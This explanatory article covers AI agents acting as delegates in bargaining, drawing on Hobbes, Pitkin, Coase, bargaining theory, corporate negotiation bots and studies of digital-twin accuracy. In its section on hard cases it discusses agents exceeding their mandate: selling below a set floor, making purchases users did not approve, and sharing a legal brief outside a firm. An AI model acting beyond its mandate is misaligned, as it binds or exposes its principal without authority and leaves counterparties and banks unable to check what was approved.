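# AI agents as stand-ins for people in bargaining and strategic decisions

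## What it means for an AI agent to stand in for someone

An AI stand-in is an AI system that takes the place of a person, group or organisation in a decision. Some stand-ins act on the instructions of the person they replace, for example to haggle over a price, switch a phone contract or answer questions at a meeting. Others are models of people who gave no instructions, such as a simulated electorate that a government consults before it settles on a policy. Most current stand-ins run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Stand-ins raise questions that political philosophers and lawyers have long argued about, including what entitles one party to speak for another and what follows when the speaker gets it wrong.

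### How a language model comes to act for a person

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software acts on that text. The software shows the model a web page or an incoming message, the model writes what to do next, and the software does it and shows the model the result. This repeats until the task is over. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as anything that can perceive its environment and act on it autonomously in pursuit of a goal. In its example, a user asks for a better mobile phone contract. The agent gets a list of offers from a price-comparison site, picks one, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges payment of the cancellation fee from the user's bank account.

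To serve a particular person, the agent also needs to know what that person wants. It usually learns this from a written brief or a short interview. The answers become a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every message. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an office marketplace, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they would buy and sell, then haggled for them without coming back for approval. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents join group deliberations for their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps what it learns in a document called a memory, and uses that document to write a short opinion for each deliberation. Users can edit the memory to change how the agent behaves in all of them. Neither project trained a new model for each person. The same model can sell for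 one person and buy for another, with only the instructions changed.

An AI agent that stands in for someone is a delegate. The person it acts for is its principal, and its instructions and their limits are its mandate.

### Ana, Ben and the bicycle

Ana wants to sell her bicycle. A shop has offered her $40, so she will take $40 or more from anyone else. Ben wants to buy it, and since he can get a similar one across town for $70, he will pay up to $70. These figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept, and neither knows the other's.

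If they trade at a price of p dollars, Ana gains p − 40 dollars and Ben gains 70 − p. The two gains add up to $30 whatever the price, and this total is the surplus, the value the deal creates compared with no deal. At $55 each of them gains $15. At $65 Ana gains $25 and Ben $5. In bargaining, the parties have to discover that a deal is possible and also agree on how to divide the surplus. A tactic that helps one of them get a larger share, such as bluffing about their limit, can keep them from discovering that a deal is possible. If Ben's limit had been $35, no price would have suited both, and the right outcome would have been no sale.

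A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Selling at any price from $40 to $70 is a Pareto improvement over no sale, including at the two ends, where one party gains the whole $30 and the other breaks even. Raising the price from $55 to $60 is not one, because Ben pays the extra $5 that Ana receives. The concept is therefore a reason to make the deal, but it doesn't help in choosing a price within that range.

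Ana and Ben can each send an agent as a delegate. Ana's agent asks for $70, Ben's offers $45, and after a few messages they agree on $55. For each agent, the other side is the counterparty. Ana's mandate does not have to tell her agent her true reservation value. She may set a floor of $50 to leave herself a margin, even though she would accept $40.

### Hobbes on who owns the words

When Ana's and Ben's agents agree by exchanging text that Ana owes Ben a bicycle, Ana herself apparently owes it. The classic explanation comes from Thomas Hobbes, in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes borrows his vocabulary from the theatre, where the Latin *persona* meant a disguise or mask. He calls the one who speaks the actor and the one who owns the actor's words the author. Authority is the right to do an act, and the actor has it by commission from the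 person whose right it is. For bargaining, the important consequence is that an actor who makes a covenant (a binding agreement) by authority binds the author "no less than if he had made it himself."

An author owns what the actor does as far as the commission allows, "but no further", and anyone who deals with an actor without knowing its authority does so at their own risk. If the actor only pretended to have authority, the agreement binds only the actor, "there being no author but himself."

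*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) calls Hobbes's account of authors and actors, written some 375 years earlier, a fair description of an AI agent. The description holds for deals within the agent's mandate. Hobbes discussed people who speak for things, such as the overseer of a bridge, while an AI delegate is a thing that speaks for a person. But the commission binds the author (the person represented), so the rule seems to hold even when the actor is a program. Hobbes's rule about pretended authority applies less well. He could leave the disappointed counterparty to pursue the actor because his actors were people with property, whereas a program has nothing to collect.

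### Pitkin's senses of representation

Hobbes explains who owes what after the deal, but he gives Ana no way to say that her agent did a poor job. She needs the distinctions that the political theorist Hanna Pitkin drew in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Pitkin defines representing as making present again someone who is absent. People use the word in several ways, with different standards for judging a representative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out these uses side by side.

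Authorisation concerns how the representative got the position. Ana's brief authorises her agent, and the only questions are whether she gave it and how much it allowed. Accountability concerns what the represented can do afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the political scientist Jane Mansbridge separated two meanings of the term: the representative may have to explain itself, or the represented may be able to punish it. Ana can read the log of the bargaining and switch the agent off, but it is doubtful that switching it off punishes it. Pitkin treats both authorisation and accountability as formal matters, and neither sets a standard for how well the representative behaves between being authorised and being held to account.

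A representative in this descriptive sense is good if it accurately resembles the person it stands for. For an AI stand-in, this means fidelity, or how closely its judgements match that person's. Acting in someone's interest, which Pitkin calls substantive representation, is a different standard, and people disagree about how to apply it. If Ana says she wants a quick sale at any price above $40, her agent might serve her by taking the first offer of $41, or by holding out for $60 because she will be glad of the money next week. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) points out that most research on AI representatives scores them against what people say in surveys, and argues for also considering models that act in people's best interests when these differ from their immediate preferences. (Political theorists call the first sort of representative a delegate and the second a trustee, a narrower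 use of "delegate" than the one above.) *Political Representation*, an article in the journal *Raisons politiques*, places substantive representation between the two, with a representative who acts in people's interest and responds to their wishes, and is neither an independent expert nor an errand-runner. Pitkin also describes a symbolic sense, in which a representative is good to the extent that the represented accept it.

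An agent can easily stand in for someone in one of these senses but not another. Ana's brother may know exactly what she would say to every offer and still have no right to sell her bicycle. An agent that accepts the first offer of $41 has her authority and can show her its log, but it has sold the bicycle for up to $29 less than it could have.

### Delegates, simulated stakeholders, advisers and mediators

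Suppose that before bargaining with Ben, a student who needs a bicycle by Monday, Ana asks a language model to play him and tries a few prices on it. The simulated Ben gives in at $65. The model is also standing in for someone, but the real Ben owes nothing as a result and may never hear of it. He is a simulated stakeholder, because Ana consults a model of him without asking him.

Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* explains the difference with a courtroom example. A lawyer represents her client before the court, and in her closing statement she also represents her client *as* an innocent bystander. The first relation has two terms, x acts for y. The second has three, x portrays y as z, and the portrayal can be wrong about z. Ana's delegate acts for Ana, while her simulation portrays Ben as a student in a hurry. The delegate also relies on a portrayal, because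 its instructions describe what Ana wants. But it can bind Ana because she sent it, even if that description is inaccurate, whereas even an accurate simulation of Ben has no power to bind him.

In Pitkin's terms, a simulated stakeholder can resemble a person without being authorised by them or accountable to them. It might even lead to a decision that serves the person's interests, by luck or because whoever ran it meant well. Low and colleagues stress the lack of accountability, since people who are simulated have no way to see, sanction or correct a system that may affect their lives. On their own platform, users can inspect, change or withdraw what the agent wrote in their name.

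Advisers and mediators have roles close to a delegate's, but they don't bind anyone. An adviser tells Ana that $60 would be a sensible asking price and leaves the decision to her. Many of the "AI doubles" now on sale are advisers with a real person's face or voice. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes Lennybot, a chatbot version of the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky, which holds about 100 conversations a day and advised the article's writer on an imaginary peanut brittle company. Lennybot gives advice in Rachitsky's place, but this puts him under no obligation to the caller. A mediator hears from both Ana and Ben and proposes $55 without acting for either of them, and either may refuse. The Habermas Machine, which Low and colleagues discuss, mediates for groups by using participants' opinions to draft statements meant to win wide agreement. Its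 participants have to stay and keep reading and writing, whereas a delegate is meant to let its principal leave.

### Three hard cases

In the first case, an agent exceeds its mandate. Ana has set a floor of $50, and her agent sells the bicycle for $45. Under Hobbes's rule, the agent had no authority to sell for less than $50, so Ana is not the author of this sale and owes nothing. Yet the sale served her interests slightly, because $45 is more than the shop's $40. It seems best to judge authority separately for each act. The agent was Ana's delegate when it refused $30 but had no principal when it accepted $45, even though its code, instructions and manner never changed.

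That answer assumes the counterparty could have checked the price floor, but often neither it nor the bank can. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information each participant saw, which helps in a dispute, but according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), it doesn't help when the agent buys something its user did not approve. Other limits are harder to set than a price floor. Ana's instructions probably don't mention whether the agent may include her lock in the sale or accept payment next month. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a lawyer who tells an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback and finds that it has gone outside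 the firm, which no written instruction forbade. Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge", but nearly every useful delegate has to judge something.

The digital twin, an AI double that its owner sends to a meeting, is harder to classify because owners send it to do different things. Burleigh (2026), in *CEO of a $25.9 billion bank had his AI clone lead*, reports that in April 2026 Sam Sidhu, the chief executive of Customers Bank, told analysts half an hour into an earnings call that an AI clone had been delivering his prepared remarks. Although Sidhu disclosed this late, he was still the author of the words, because the clone was reading a script.

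Bai, Grønbæk and colleagues (2025), in *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent*, let the twin do a little more. In their virtual-reality meetings, an absent colleague answers the agenda items in advance, and a stand-in gives each answer when the discussion reaches it. The colleague later watches the recording from the stand-in's position and replies to whatever it could not handle. Across two studies with 45 participants, in which the researchers triggered the stand-in's behaviour by hand, those present treated its answers as genuine input from the absentee and used them in reaching a decision. This trust was justified because the absentee had supplied the answers. A twin that infers what its owner would say may well receive the same trust for a guess. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, argue that a colleague who doubts such a twin cannot tell whether its picture of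 the owner is incomplete, whether the colleague has misjudged the owner, or whether the model has made something up. They say twins should never impersonate their owners or commit actions for them.

A twin under that restriction provides evidence about its owner, with the owner's permission. If the owner lets it vote on the agenda, it becomes a delegate. If a colleague builds it from her old emails without telling her, it is a simulated stakeholder. All three could run on identical software. These distinctions will soon matter in job interviews. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) describes a platform where job seekers turn their CVs and work samples into a twin that recruiters can question. The platform's founder imagines recruiters sending agents of their own. If a candidate sends a twin to explain a gap in her work history, a wrong answer seems to be her responsibility,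 even if she didn't expect it, because she commissioned the twin to answer that question.

The last case is a model of a voter built from survey data. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) gives language models the sociodemographic profiles of individuals, collects the models' probabilities for how each would vote, and adds them up. The totals reproduce key features of real election results, but the paper does not claim that the method shows how any one person votes. Because the resemblance is only shown for the group, this is clearly simulation. Other work is closer to the line between simulation and delegation. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) discusses an attempt to train models on survey data from the 2022 Brazilian election to predict an individual's political preferences, so that they might act as that person's proxy. Even if the prediction were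 excellent, the respondent would only have answered a questionnaire. For the model to vote as her delegate, she would have to knowingly appoint it.

### Individuals, organisations and societies

Ana's brief authorises her agent. If a bicycle cooperative took her place, somebody would have to decide who may write the brief. If the manager sets a floor of $40 and some members want to give the bicycle to a school, the agent's authority depends on the cooperative's rules about who can sign on its behalf. Hobbes gives the example of a hospital, which can have a representative but can't appoint one, so the authority has to come from its owners or governors. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) instead links agents that stand for members of a political party, and uses their viewpoints and records to form a digital twin of the whole party. The twin portrays the party but doesn't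 speak for anyone in it unless the party adopts it under its own rules.

A society has no manager, and Hobbes held that it has no single will before someone represents it. In his view, a multitude becomes one person only when one representative speaks for it with the consent of each member "in particular". *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes something close to this in software, giving every citizen an AI agent that reads each legislative proposal and votes on it according to the citizen's preferences. These authorisations could be counted, but they would not cover the rule that turns millions of votes into a decision. On Habermolt, agents rank rival statements and the platform declares one the group's consensus. A user may have authorised an agent in general but be unaware of most of the deliberations it joins, and nobody has specifically authorised the winning statement.

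Even a single model of "the public" that no citizen appointed may come to count as a representative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that charities, lobbyists and international bodies already act for publics that never elected them. It cites the political scientist Andrew Rehfeld's theory that a person is a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one. If that theory extends to programs, a ministry that accepted a simulated public as the voice of its citizens would make it their representative, even though no citizen had any part in the decision.

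## The case for delegation: cheaper bargaining and an advocate for everyone

The main argument for letting AI agents bargain on people's behalf is economic. Many deals that would benefit both sides never happen because finding a partner, haggling and drawing up a contract would cost more than the deal is worth. AI agents do this work cheaply, so more of these deals should happen, including for people who could never have paid a negotiator.

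### Coase and the cost of making a deal

The argument starts from *The Problem of Social Cost* by the economist Ronald Coase (1960), which discusses an 1879 English case. A doctor had built a consulting room next to a confectioner's kitchen and then complained about the noise of the machinery. The court sided with the doctor. Coase argued that the ruling need not have decided whether the machinery ran, because the doctor could sell his right to quiet to the confectioner.

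Suppose that running the machinery is worth $500 to the confectioner and quiet is worth $300 to the doctor. Any payment between $300 and $500 leaves both better off, so the confectioner pays the doctor and the machinery runs. If the court had sided with the confectioner, the doctor would have had to pay at least $500 for quiet, which is more than it is worth to him. The machinery runs either way, and the ruling only determines whether the confectioner has to pay. Economists later named this result the Coase theorem. It assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called very unrealistic. To trade, he pointed out, two parties have to find each other, state their terms, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it.

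These are transaction costs, and a deal happens only if its surplus is larger than they are. The doctor and the confectioner have a surplus of $200 to share, so if lawyers and meetings would cost them $250, they leave things as the court left them. Ana's deal with Ben for her bicycle has a surplus of $30. If an evening of messages and a trip across town would take $35 worth of their time, Ana sells to the shop instead.

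### What agents make cheaper

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could perform all the activities that create transaction costs (learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance) at very low marginal cost. Some agents will replace human intermediaries such as estate agents and headhunters. The chapter puts more weight on tasks that nobody would otherwise have attempted, because even finding out whether they were worthwhile took too much effort.

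Agents also change how long it makes sense to bargain. In standard models, both parties want to finish quickly because their time is scarce. An agent uses computing power instead of its principal's time, so it can run many negotiations at once and start them early. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that begins negotiating a rental for summer 2027 in January 2026.

Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could widen access to negotiators by offering experience at a low price. A family that buys a home once a decade faces professionals who do it every day, and an agent that draws on millions of transactions could close much of that gap. Human agents often charge a percentage of the sale, while software costs almost nothing to copy, which should hold its price down. Shahidi and colleagues add that prices could still rise with the stakes if agents bargain better with more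 computing power.

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay by Séb Krier, takes the idea much further. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having a "personal advocate", an agent with detailed knowledge of its user's preferences that bargains over matters now left to regulation. The parents of a child with asthma might have an agent that charges diesel trucks a fee for using their street. Each truck's agent would compare the fee with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needed to get to hospital, everyone's agents would drop the fee.

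His best example is a factory that wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. If the extra pollution would cost each of them $50, the total harm is $500,000, yet nobody will spend a week organising the neighbours to save $50. In Krier's scheme, their agents form a coalition almost instantly and give the factory a single price. Delegation could probably help poorer people most in cases like this, since they are often numerous and have no one to organise them. The idea already has some official backing. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency, describes a future in which AI agents are people's "faithful representatives".

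### Companies that already negotiate this way

Large companies were the first to use such agents at scale. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), hiring people to negotiate with these small suppliers would have cost more than it brought in, which is the kind of failure Coase described.

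In January 2021, Walmart's Canadian business began a three-month trial of a chatbot made by Pactum. The chatbot asked suppliers of goods such as carts and other store equipment for discounts or later payment dates. In return, it could offer them 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before Walmart ended a contract. Previously, Walmart could end contracts without notice. Of the 89 suppliers that took part, 64% reached an agreement, against a target of 20%, and negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. After Walmart expanded the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa, the chatbot closed deals with 68% of the suppliers it approached, and the average saving was 3%.

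One of the article's authors had restarted the project at Walmart, and the company's buyers had picked suppliers from whom they expected better terms, so other companies may do less well. Walmart's savings also don't measure the total gain to both sides, because a discount only moves money from supplier to buyer. The longer notice period, however, may well have been worth more to the supplier than it cost Walmart. Suppliers were free to refuse, so those who agreed presumably thought they were better off. But Walmart, the larger party, had the AI agent, while the small suppliers typed their own replies.

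Companies give their agents different amounts of authority. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart's agents settle restocking terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval, while at the shipping company Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement. By July 2026, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were using AI negotiators at scale and signing binding contracts, according to *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026).

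Shoppers are now getting AI agents too. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reports that Walmart will let customers register an outside agent on their account and either approve each purchase or set a spending limit, such as $50 or $200. Meta's shopping agent, Muse, had more than 10 million downloads within about a month of its launch.

### Adviser, coach and delegate compared

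A delegate saves people the most effort, but many would rather have an adviser. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested what people give up by choosing an adviser. Their 243 participants played a trading game in groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours, and the colours were worth different amounts to different players, who knew only their own values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined.

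Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could decline the help on any turn, and nobody could see whether the others were using it. Zhu and colleagues measured each group's gains as a share of the largest possible gains in that game. They compared the results with an earlier experiment, in which groups without AI had reached 0.537.

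| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Share of proposals for which players used it | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Change in group gains compared with no AI | +0.006 | +0.026 | +0.084 |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI. People preferred the adviser by a wide margin, but it added almost nothing to a group's gains. Access to the delegate raised those gains by about 16%. The preference is clear in the data, but the evidence for the delegate's effect is only suggestive, because its p-value of 0.033 rises to 0.10 after correction for the three comparisons.

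Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players edited 29% of the adviser's proposals before sending them, more often making the trade smaller than larger, and sent about 70% of coached offers unchanged. This explanation is incomplete because the difference was larger among accepted offers that players made by hand, where there was no AI proposal to edit. Those offers created an average joint surplus of 3.11 in delegate games and 2.68 in adviser games, while accepted offers made with AI help created almost the same amount in both (3.29 and 3.20). Waiting for the model also used up about ten seconds of each 60-second turn, which left people with an adviser or a coach less time to think.

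Players who had access to the delegate but never used it for a proposal gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier experiment without AI, and slightly more than those who did use it. This might mean that good offers from agents benefit all players, including people without an agent. The evidence is weak, though, with a corrected p-value of 0.16. Zhu and colleagues warn that strong bargainers may have chosen to play without the delegate, and they found no such benefit in adviser games, where players accepted just as many AI-assisted offers.

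The experimenters also set the value of every chip, so no one had to explain their preferences to an agent. Even so, the result is awkward for designers, because the version most people want seems to help least. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent acts unless its user objects within a set time.

### Deals that fail even when talk is free

Even if agents eliminated transaction costs, they could still miss worthwhile deals because bargainers may hide what they would accept. Ben has a reason to hide that he would pay $70, and so does an agent working for him. Ana's agent could ask a thousand times and still not get an answer it can trust.

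The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem has no general solution. Take a seller with reservation value s and a buyer with reservation value b. Each knows only their own value and regards the other's as an independent random draw from a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap. No bargaining procedure can then meet all four of these conditions:

- trade happens whenever b is greater than s, and never when it is smaller;
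- each party does best by acting on their true value;
- neither party expects to lose by taking part;
- nobody outside the deal puts in money.

The theorem covers every possible exchange of messages, however long, so faster or more patient agents cannot escape it.

To see why, suppose the buyer's and seller's values are independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a procedure achieves every worthwhile trade. A buyer with value b then trades with probability b, the chance that the seller's value is lower. He could get better terms by pretending that his value was slightly lower. To keep him honest, the procedure must let his expected gain rise with b at the rate b, which gives him at least b²/2. Averaged over all buyers, that is 1/6. By the same reasoning, the seller also needs an average of 1/6. But the average surplus from all the worthwhile trades is only 1/6,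 so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, also in 1983, worked out how much of the gains from trade a simple procedure loses. Buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose the item is worth s to the seller and b to the buyer, both between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by switching alone), the seller asks for 1/4 + 2s/3 and the buyer offers 1/12 + 2b/3. The seller asks for more than her true value unless that value is very high, and the buyer usually offers less than his. As a result, they trade only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4.

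On a scale from $0 to $100, Ana would ask for $51.67 and Ben would offer $55, so they would trade at about $53. If Ben's limit were $60, he would offer $48.33, and they would lose a deal worth $20 to them.

To find the total loss, write g for the gap b − s. Gaps between 0 and 1 occur with density 1 − g, so the surplus that the parties realise is the integral of g(1 − g) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. The possible surplus is 1/6, so they realise 27/32 of it, or about 84%, and lose the rest. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average for these values. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable.

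Defenders of delegation can accept this figure, because 84% of the surplus is a large improvement on none where transaction costs used to prevent any bargaining. Agents can also approach many possible partners at once, as Shahidi and colleagues expect, and competition makes bluffing riskier. The loss shrinks quickly in markets with many buyers and sellers. An agent might also infer Ben's limit from data about him, which would rescue the deal without relying on his honesty, but Ana could then charge him $69. Shahidi and colleagues note that personalised prices can make a market more efficient without determining who benefits.

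Having more parties helps only if each of them is replaceable. In another of Krier's examples, a developer wants to put up an ugly building and needs the consent of every homeowner nearby, so any of them can hold out for a huge payment. Krier proposes that the owners privately enter the lowest sum they would accept and let software turn these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. He argues that exaggerating would then be pointless, because it would risk the deal without increasing anyone's payment. But if every owner must agree and all get the same payment, the highest figure sets that payment, so the owner who enters it can raise the payment by exaggerating. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that when a project needs everyone's consent and no outsider contributes, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows, even for a project well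 worth doing. Krier also proposes taxing people on the price they claim, which, like some other market rules, rewards honesty. Someone would have to impose the tax, however, so the bargain would no longer be entirely voluntary.

### Costs that agents add

Some transaction costs are useful. A job applicant who spends an evening on a letter shows that she wants this job in particular. When AI writes the letters, employers receive far more of them and learn less from each. Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion and cite evidence that it is already happening. Sending another application makes sense for each applicant but burdens the employer and the other applicants. A reader commenting on Krier's Cosmos Institute essay made the same objection, but added that AI interviewers might improve matching again, so the net effect is hard to predict.

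Sellers may respond to better shoppers by making prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to remove price differences between shops by making searching easier, but Shahidi and colleagues point out that this largely failed to happen. Sellers may also block agents. According to The Straits Times, Amazon blocks outside shopping agents, including Muse, while it promotes its own. A shopper's agent can hardly look for the best price if it can't search the largest American online retailer.

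The usual reply is to deliberately restore some of the expense or effort that agents remove. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to charge for posts and ask for proof of identity. They also describe a service from the internet company Cloudflare that lets websites charge agents for reading their pages. A small fee per application would discourage mass mailing and still be less of a burden than an evening's work. But it would be a new barrier for applicants without money, who previously needed only time to apply. Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare as an empirical question.

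### Existing wealth, starting rights and things not for sale

A voluntary deal is a Pareto improvement over what the parties had before, but that doesn't justify what they had before. In the noise case, the doctor ends up at least $300 better off if the law gives him the right to quiet than if it doesn't. Wealth can also affect whether the machinery runs. Suppose the doctor is poor and could pay at most $300 for quiet, but wouldn't sell the right to it for less than $800 if he already had it. The machinery, worth $500 to the confectioner, then runs if the confectioner holds the right and stops if the doctor does. Both outcomes are efficient in Coase's sense, so making bargaining easier is no basis for choosing between them.

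Krier accepts this. He gives the example of a poor farmer who sells the right to pollute his land because he needs cash now, and he adds that people tend to demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. He proposes starting with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and letting democratic politics change them. To help people with little money, he suggests free basic agents, comparable to public defenders, or vouchers for computing power. These would cover the cost of bargaining, but a tenant with an excellent free agent and $20 could still bid only $20. The vouchers might not even make the bargaining equal if richer people buy better agents. Krier observes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, but the same may not be true of agents that perform better with more computing power.

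Krier also limits what may have a price. He would leave some decisions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, to a vote in which everyone counts equally, and he wants the state to prohibit catastrophic risks such as engineered pathogens. It is not always clear which decisions should be kept out of bargaining, and his own examples include some that arguably should be. The developer's building is a question of neighbourhood character, but Krier settles it by payment. His neighbour in labour gets to hospital because other people's agents value her journey highly enough to waive their fees. Most people would say she has a right to use the road however those agents value her journey.

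Vote selling is a harder case for the argument that trades are good because both sides gain. A citizen who doesn't care about an election and a candidate who does could both gain from a sale, but everyone else would lose. Laws forbid such sales, and the difficulty of finding and paying thousands of sellers has also helped prevent them. Agents would remove that difficulty, just as they would remove the obstacles that stop Ana from selling her bicycle to Ben.

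## How well an agent can know what a person wants

An agent that bargains for a person is useful only if it pursues what that person wants. Researchers measure how closely an agent matches a person by asking both the same questions and comparing their answers. The score depends heavily on which questions they ask and what they count as a match.

### Project Swap: a five-minute chat and ten books

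Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) is a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted with Claude about what they like to read. A Claude agent then bargained for each of them with the other agents on an open trading floor, trying to get its person a book to enjoy over the summer. To check how well the agents represented people, Anthropic also had each participant rank ten books by interest. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs of books.

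Ten books make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and the agent agrees with its person on a pair if both favour the same book. An agent that guessed would agree on 22.5 pairs on average. Agreement on 61% means about 27.5 pairs, five more than guessing. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of rank correlation, is the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here it is 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22.

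The 61% is a weak basis for choosing someone's book, though Anthropic is fair to call it surprisingly good for such a short conversation. If a reader's liking for the books and the agent's estimates of it both follow bell curves, a tau of 0.22 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.34. When the agent picks one of the ten books for her, she then gets, on average, about a third of the improvement over a random book that she would get by picking for herself. Some of that third may reflect the books' general popularity rather than her own taste, because an agent that ranked them by popularity alone would probably beat 50% too.

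The agents traded well, and Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because of what they didn't know about the people they represented. If an agent wrongly believes that a reader prefers thrillers to history, better haggling only makes it more likely to get her a thriller. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions, and the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. A stronger model might also make better guesses from the same chat, but it can't use facts that nobody mentioned.

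Interviews in Project Deal lasted less than ten minutes, and Anthropic reports that one employee's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. The agent judged his taste correctly and would have scored well on a ranking test, but it didn't know he already had the snowboard.

### What counts as a match

Suppose 100 cyclists each say whether they would sell their bicycle for $50, and half say yes. A model that predicts 50 acceptances gets the group average exactly right, even if it assigns them to the 50 people who would refuse. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling a model's answers among the people it simulates would not change the average. Matching the average can be useful to a pollster, but an agent acting for one cyclist has to know what that cyclist would say.

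Individual accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer as the person. People don't always give the same answer twice, so many studies ask each person the same questions again, usually two weeks later, and divide the model's accuracy by the share of answers the person repeats. If Ana repeats 80% of her answers and a model matches 72% of them, its relative accuracy is 90%. A relative score of 1.0 means the model predicts someone's answers as well as their own earlier answers do (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026).

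A model's relative score can exceed 1.0, so a score of 1.0 doesn't mean perfect prediction. Suppose a person answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, more or less at random. If she is asked twice, her two answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time. A relative score also looks high whenever most people give the same answer, because a model can then do well without knowing anything about the individual.

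### Models of 1,052 people who agreed to an interview

The best-known attempt to model named, consenting individuals appeared in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. Its current version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a personality test, and played some games with real money. The model received a person's interview transcript, their answers to other survey questions, or both, with an instruction to imitate that person.

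The table gives results for 150 survey questions. In the last column, 0% is the score for always giving the sample's most common answer, and 100% is the consistency of people's own answers.

| Basis for the prediction | Raw accuracy | Relative to people's own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
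| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey, with a model fine-tuned on other people's answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A stand-in that gives everybody the same answers already gets a relative score of 75%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 2024 version's widely repeated figure of 85% was also a relative score, not a rate of agreement. Interviews do help, though. Knowing a person's age, sex, race and politics barely improves the model's predictions over giving the most common answer, while a two-hour interview closes half the gap.

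Shorter interviews might be nearly as good. When Park and colleagues removed a random four-fifths of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A 24-minute interview might still do worse, because the remaining fifth came from a conversation that had covered everything. How the material is arranged may matter too. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) tests records that separate who a person is, how they approach choices and what they value. Such a record would list Ana's habit of taking the first decent offer separately from her wish for a quick sale.

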